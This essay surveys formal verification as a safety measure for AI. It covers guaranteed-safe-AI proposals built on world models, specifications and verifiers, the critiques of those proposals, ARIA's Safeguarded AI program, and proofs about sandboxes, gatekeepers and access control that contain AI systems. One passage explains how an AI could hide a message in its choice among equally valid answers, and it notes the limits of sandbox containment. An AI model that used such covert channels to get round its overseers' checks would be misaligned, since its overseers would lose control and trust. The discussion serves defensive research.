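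For a network the size of a frontier language model, it is better to prove properties of the surrounding program than of the network itself. Agents can prove that the program blocks forbidden actions whatever the network outputs, as the xv6 theorem does for an unverified program in its sandbox. The proof doesn't involve the network's parameters, so it doesn't get harder as the network grows. It can rule out only harms that someone has defined as actions the program controls. Proposals for guaranteed safe AI try to extend this to effects in the physical world. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark questions whether people need to deploy very powerful networks at all. One alternative is to have the network write an ordinary program, prove it correct, and deploy only that program.

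## Proofs about AI systems acting in the world

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed that powerful AI systems should come with a quantitative guarantee about their effects on the world. The 17 co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. Their design has a world model that describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the AI or its plans against both. They use "safety" in the everyday sense, so the specification can require more than the absence of one particular bad event.

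AI agents have greatly reduced the labor the verifier requires, at least for software. There is little evidence so far that they have reduced it for the world model or the specification.

### A plan, a model and a rule

Suppose an AI controls the pump that fills a water tank. The tank now holds 60 liters, and the AI plans to pump in 8 liters a minute for ten minutes.

- World model: people draw between 5 and 10 liters a minute.
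- Safety specification: the tank always holds between 10 and 90 liters.

After *t* minutes the tank holds at least 60 − 2*t* liters and at most 60 + 3*t*. After ten minutes it holds between 40 and 90 liters, so the verifier accepts the plan. It would reject the same plan extended to eleven minutes, because the tank could then hold 93 liters.

The model gives a range for how much water people will use instead of predicting the amount, and the proof covers every pattern of use within that range. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behavior this way because they doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both accurate and readable.

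They rank each component by how much safety it would provide. World models range from none, through black-box simulators learned from data, to models audited by experts and models proved consistent with the laws of physics. Verifiers range from ad hoc tests to proofs short enough for a person to read. Specifications range from none to one that "completely encodes all things that humans might want, in all contexts". The xv6 theorem would rank low among specifications because it is a hand-written statement of limited properties.

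Their examples vary just as widely in difficulty. When translating code between languages, the original program supplies most of the specification, much as it did in lf-lean. A household robot's specification includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", which nobody has formalized.

### What each part costs

The table sets the costs from the verified software projects beside what the same work would involve for a physical system.

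| Part | In software projects | For a physical system |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | $467 in model charges for a cryptographic library; under $3,000 in subscriptions for xv6 | Computing time, and more of it if a neural network makes the decisions |
| Specification | A dozen rounds of review for one algorithm; 4,600 lines of definitions to read for xv6 | Deciding which risks are acceptable, and to whom |
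| Building the model | For xv6, mostly adopting an existing 21,000-line processor model | Collecting knowledge from specialists |
| Validating the model | For xv6, six minutes of automatic tests in each full check | Measuring the real system under real conditions |

One example of the model-building work is a project by the start-up HASH, which is studying how AI could run pharmaceutical supply chains safely. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, supports the project. According to ARIA's program page, *Safeguarded AI*, HASH interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of its processes, and looked for promising applications. AI agents can write up what people say in such interviews, but someone still has to find those people and ask the right questions.

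Validation is even harder to speed up. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how errors in the model weaken a guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A controller that acts once a second takes 3,600 steps in an hour. If ε is one in a million, the guaranteed probability of safety for that hour is 99.6%. If ε is one in ten thousand, it falls to 70%.

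Someone has to establish ε by observation. By a standard statistical rule, seeing no error in three million independent steps gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a million. The controller would take 35 days to run that many steps. Showing a rate below one in a billion would take 95 years, or one year with 95 identical systems. Faster proof-writing doesn't shorten the observation time, and the observations count only if conditions stay the same. Dalrymple and colleagues raise this second problem for testing self-driving cars, since people may start to drive more aggressively around them.

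They also argue that the cost is spread over time, because a specification and a verification method can be reused, while safety tests have to be repeated for every new AI system. This argument is most convincing for a barrier that doesn't depend on how the AI works, such as the xv6 sandbox. A world model needs more upkeep because, as they say, powerful AI will probably change the conditions in which people use it.

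### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that methods that learn with large amounts of computing eventually overtake methods built on human knowledge. If he is right, hand-written world models will do worse than learned ones, and an AI limited to plans that can be verified against a hand-written model will lose to an unrestricted competitor. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software written by AI but argues that building it instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

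Dalrymple and colleagues plan for AI to do most of the building. Language models could write the world model as a readable program that includes probabilities, and experts could audit it. AI could also propose specifications, criticize them, and find cases where two candidates disagree. A model of the world can be much simpler than a program that acts well in it. The rules of chess fit on a page, while a program that plays chess well is far more complex. So a team could write down only the rules and let a learned system choose the moves. This is harder for a city or a human body, because nobody has a complete set of rules for either.

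Evidence from software supports about half of this reply. Agents draft specifications quickly, and newer models are better at inferring what code is supposed to do. But Swamy had to correct the specification for Dijkstra's algorithm about a dozen times, after the agents reviewing it had approved incorrect versions.

SafeJIT is the closest test of a world model written by AI. Agents wrote its model of Linux, and faulty assumptions in that model hid two bugs in the engine until an agent based on a different AI model pointed them out. That reviewer could rely on documentation of how Linux and the processors behave, but many physical systems have no comparable documentation.

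Tegmark's own group still relies on people to write the specifications, although coding agents can write the proofs (slides for Tegmark 2026, in *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification*).

ARIA's Safeguarded AI program had planned to fund a team to adapt AI models to this kind of work, but it canceled the plan in November 2025. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the program's director, says general models had improved faster than he expected, and that many of the abilities the team was meant to develop would probably arrive without it.

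### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the proposal, argues that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world. Engineers used formal tools to check part of the computer system that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but nobody proved that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about a fifth of the risk to software, so removing every software bug would still leave most of that risk.

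He also argues that predicting exactly what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the body. In 2022 a leading project simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need a detailed description of the body's starting state, and scanning one cubic millimeter of human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data. He also objects that a valid proof about a machine doesn't establish that the machine in front of you is the one described in the proof.

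Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, answers Dickson in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She says the model has to be sound, meaning that every statement in it is true, but it doesn't have to be exact. The water tank model, for example, needs no information about who will turn on a tap, so she thinks the lack of complete starting data is much less of a problem than he suggests.

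But making a model sound can leave the verifier able to approve very little. If the engineers worry about burst pipes and widen the range of outflow from 5–10 liters a minute to 0–40, the model is almost certainly right. The tank could then lose 32 liters a minute, however, so the verifier can approve the pumping plan for only about a minute and a half. With a wide enough range, it would approve nothing. In a comment on Ammann's post, a critic who attended the workshop where the proposal was drafted called it "risible" to claim that sound models of real systems can avoid becoming vacuous. That seems too strong for a water tank or a power grid, where engineers already work with safety margins, but it is a fair worry about anything that depends on human psychology.

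Ammann applies the same idea to viruses. One could check every protein of the virus against every protein on the surface of human cells, instead of simulating a body. If no pair lets the virus into a cell, the virus can't infect anyone. She accepts that this check would also rule out some useful gene therapies and is beyond current abilities. It covers only infection, so a sequence that codes for a toxin could pass. Hatfield-Dodds says that proposals of this kind require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

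Steve Omohundro, another co-author, offers a simpler answer in the comments under Ammann's post. A biosafety board would list the permitted DNA sequences, and the synthesis machine would make only those. The proof would then have to cover only the check against the list and the machine's resistance to tampering. Such a proof is far more feasible, but it would establish much less than the one in the 2024 paper's corresponding example, where an AI judges whether any given sequence is dangerous. The board would still have to make the biological judgment, and researchers who want a sequence that isn't on the list would have to wait.

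Dickson also says the proposal promises a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe points out in a reply that the paper allows guarantees that bound the probability of harm. Dickson's complaint is fair to some advocates, who have promised more than that elsewhere, but not to the 2024 paper.

Ammann relies on monitors that compare the model's predictions with what happens, in case the model is wrong. If a pipe bursts and the tank starts losing 30 liters a minute, the level falls faster than the model allows, and a simple backup controller takes over. The critic under her post objects that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real, but the guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, which is what the monitor checks. The monitor has to leave the backup enough time to act. With 60 liters in the tank and 8 liters a minute coming in, the backup has a little over two minutes before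 the level drops below 10 liters.

One design builds this time limit into the proof. At each step, the verifier has to show only that the backup could still bring the system to safety if it took over a moment later, not that the AI's controller is always safe. The proofs cover very short periods, but the design needs a backup that works, which a self-driving car in heavy traffic may not have.

Dickson's objection about matching the proof to the machine is partly answered for software. The xv6 theorem is about the kernel's machine instructions, so an owner can compare them with the ones installed. A customer of an online service can't make that comparison. Anthropic's FlashProve prototype addresses a small part of this problem by producing evidence that a particular model wrote a particular reply.

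Ammann recommends the approach for power grids, supply chains and similar systems that science already describes well. She does not consider it promising for chatbots, or for problems that depend on what individual people do. This limit narrows the disagreement with Dickson a good deal. It also excludes persuasion and most kinds of advice, which are the most direct ways a language model affects people.

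### ARIA's change of course

The main public test of these ideas is ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI program, which began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA originally planned to show AI systems working under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy and transport. It hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper", software that blocks any action without a valid proof of safety.

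The program has since moved toward software. It took the £18 million meant for adapting AI models and put it into its open-source verification tools. It also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications, although the first-round projects, including HASH's, continue to their scheduled end. In 2026 Dalrymple became an adviser and Ammann took over as director. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and makes cybersecurity the first application.

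The aim of a funding call that closed on July 1, 2026, was to find the most ambitious security-critical systems that teams can verify today. Some teams were to build and verify components, and others were to attack them. In 2025 Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections that now link power grids and water systems.

ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress. The program had assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and ARIA says this has proved wrong. ARIA does not say that physical modeling failed, and the tools are still meant to handle physical systems and neural networks. Ammann wants a common foundation in which teams can express, combine and refine specialized modeling languages. But without the second round, there will be less evidence by 2027 about what it takes to build and validate models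 of physical systems.

The revised plan is consistent with the experience of the xv6 and SafeJIT projects about where human work will be needed. As proofs become cheaper, Ammann writes, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Part of the program therefore funds tools that help people write and audit them, for example by finding surprising cases that a specification allows.

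### The software around an AI system

Much of what keeps an AI system contained is ordinary software, so the fall in proof costs applies directly. Galois, a company that sells formal verification, names memory isolation, access control and cryptographic boundaries as targets in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, and plans to extend the work to critical AI infrastructure. The table gives some properties a team could state today.

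| Software | What a proof could establish | What it would take for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel or hypervisor (a program that runs several virtual machines on one computer) | One program or virtual machine cannot reach another's memory | The processor matches its model |
| Sandbox for code that an AI writes | The code opens only the files and connections it received | The kernel underneath works |
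| Access control | Only listed people and programs can copy the model's parameters | The list is right |
| Serving code, which runs the model for customers | One customer's text never affects another's replies | Graphics processors, drivers and compilers work |
| Gatekeeper | A machine acts only on plans with a valid proof | The world model and specification are right |

The first two are close to what the xv6 proof already covers. The serving code would be harder, partly because it has to keep customers' data apart. That is a confidentiality property, which the xv6 theorem leaves out. Confidentiality took the seL4 team more than five times as long to prove as integrity. The AI-assisted projects also modeled ordinary processors, while AI models mostly run on graphics processors.

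None of these proofs restricts what a model does through the channels it is allowed to use. A sandbox can stop an AI's program from opening a network connection, but it can't stop an employee from copying the program out and running it elsewhere. An AI can also hide information in its choice of answer. If 1,024 plans would all satisfy the specification, choosing one of them can convey a 10-bit message. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one, so that the AI can only give it or decline, which conveys one bit. That would need a much stricter specification than functional correctness, since ordinary specifications allow many correct answers.

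### From 6,600 lines to a million

xv6 has 6,657 lines of code and SafeJIT has 6,476. The software that separates customers in a data center is much larger. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, a blog post, gives 150,000 lines for KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, which several large cloud providers use. It gives 50,000 for Firecracker, the virtual machine monitor behind some of Amazon's cloud services.

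The next table extrapolates labor in person-years and is not a forecast. It multiplies the labor on each project, 0.56 person-years for xv6 and 0.08 for SafeJIT, by the ratio of the sizes (linear growth) or by the square of that ratio (the growth that the seL4 records suggest).

| System | Lines of code | xv6, linear | xv6, quadratic | SafeJIT, linear | SafeJIT, quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
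| Firecracker | 50,000 | 4.2 | 32 | 0.6 | 4.8 |
| Any system | 100,000 | 8.4 | 126 | 1.2 | 19 |
| KVM | 150,000 | 13 | 284 | 1.9 | 43 |
| Any system | 1,000,000 | 84 | 12,600 | 12 | 1,900 |

The SafeJIT columns apply only to a proof that the program never crashes, while the xv6 columns apply to a theorem about what the whole system does. At the seL4 team's 2014 figure of $139,000 per person-year, labor for an xv6-style proof of KVM would cost about $1.8 million with linear growth and about $40 million with quadratic growth.

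The projects are almost the same size, so comparing them can't show how labor grows with size. The sevenfold difference in labor comes from the strength of the theorems, the work SafeJIT reused, and how closely people supervised the agents. A third project by one of these teams, at 30,000 lines or more, would be better evidence of how labor grows than any further calculation.

Under the square law, a system would need only the labor in the linear column if it split perfectly into parts the size of the original project, so real systems fall somewhere between the two columns. Human labor may also grow more slowly than the proof, since on xv6 people worked mainly on design and invariants, and a second project could reuse the framework.

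The blog post makes a similar projection from seL4, assuming 20 person-years for 10,000 lines and quadratic growth in effort. If AI made the work ten times faster, 100,000 lines would take 200 person-years. The xv6 figure of 126 person-years implies a speed-up of about 16 over the same baseline, somewhat above the post's most plausible range of 3 to 10 for the next few years. The post's upper limit for a major effort is 7,500 person-years, a 2008 estimate of what it took to write the Linux kernel. With quadratic growth from the xv6 figure, that would be enough for about 770,000 lines.

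Computing time also grows. The quadratic projection for KVM gives about 800 million lines of proof and 1.1 million hours of agent time, or 125 agents running nonstop for a year. At the speed of the xv6 proof, a 24-core machine would take about four weeks to check the whole proof once. The faster Lean version would cut that to about six days, and several machines could share the work, but agents would have to rely on partial checks for nearly every change.

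These figures are probably too low for KVM itself. KVM runs inside the Linux kernel, which has about 40 million lines. Code with the same privileges could overwrite KVM's memory, so a proof about KVM alone would have to assume that the rest of the kernel behaves correctly. A team verifying KVM would also be working with other people's constantly changing code, whereas Kaashoek had helped write xv6. A smaller hypervisor designed for verification would avoid much of this, but cloud providers would have to switch to it. The blog post cites the discouraging example of miTLS, a verified program for secure web connections that took ten years to develop. It is little used compared with the unverified OpenSSL, partly because applications would need rewriting to work with it.

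People would also have more definitions to read. In seL4, specifications grew in proportion to code. If the same holds here, the 4,600 lines of definitions behind the xv6 theorem would grow to about 100,000 for a system the size of KVM. A theorem about isolation alone would need fewer.
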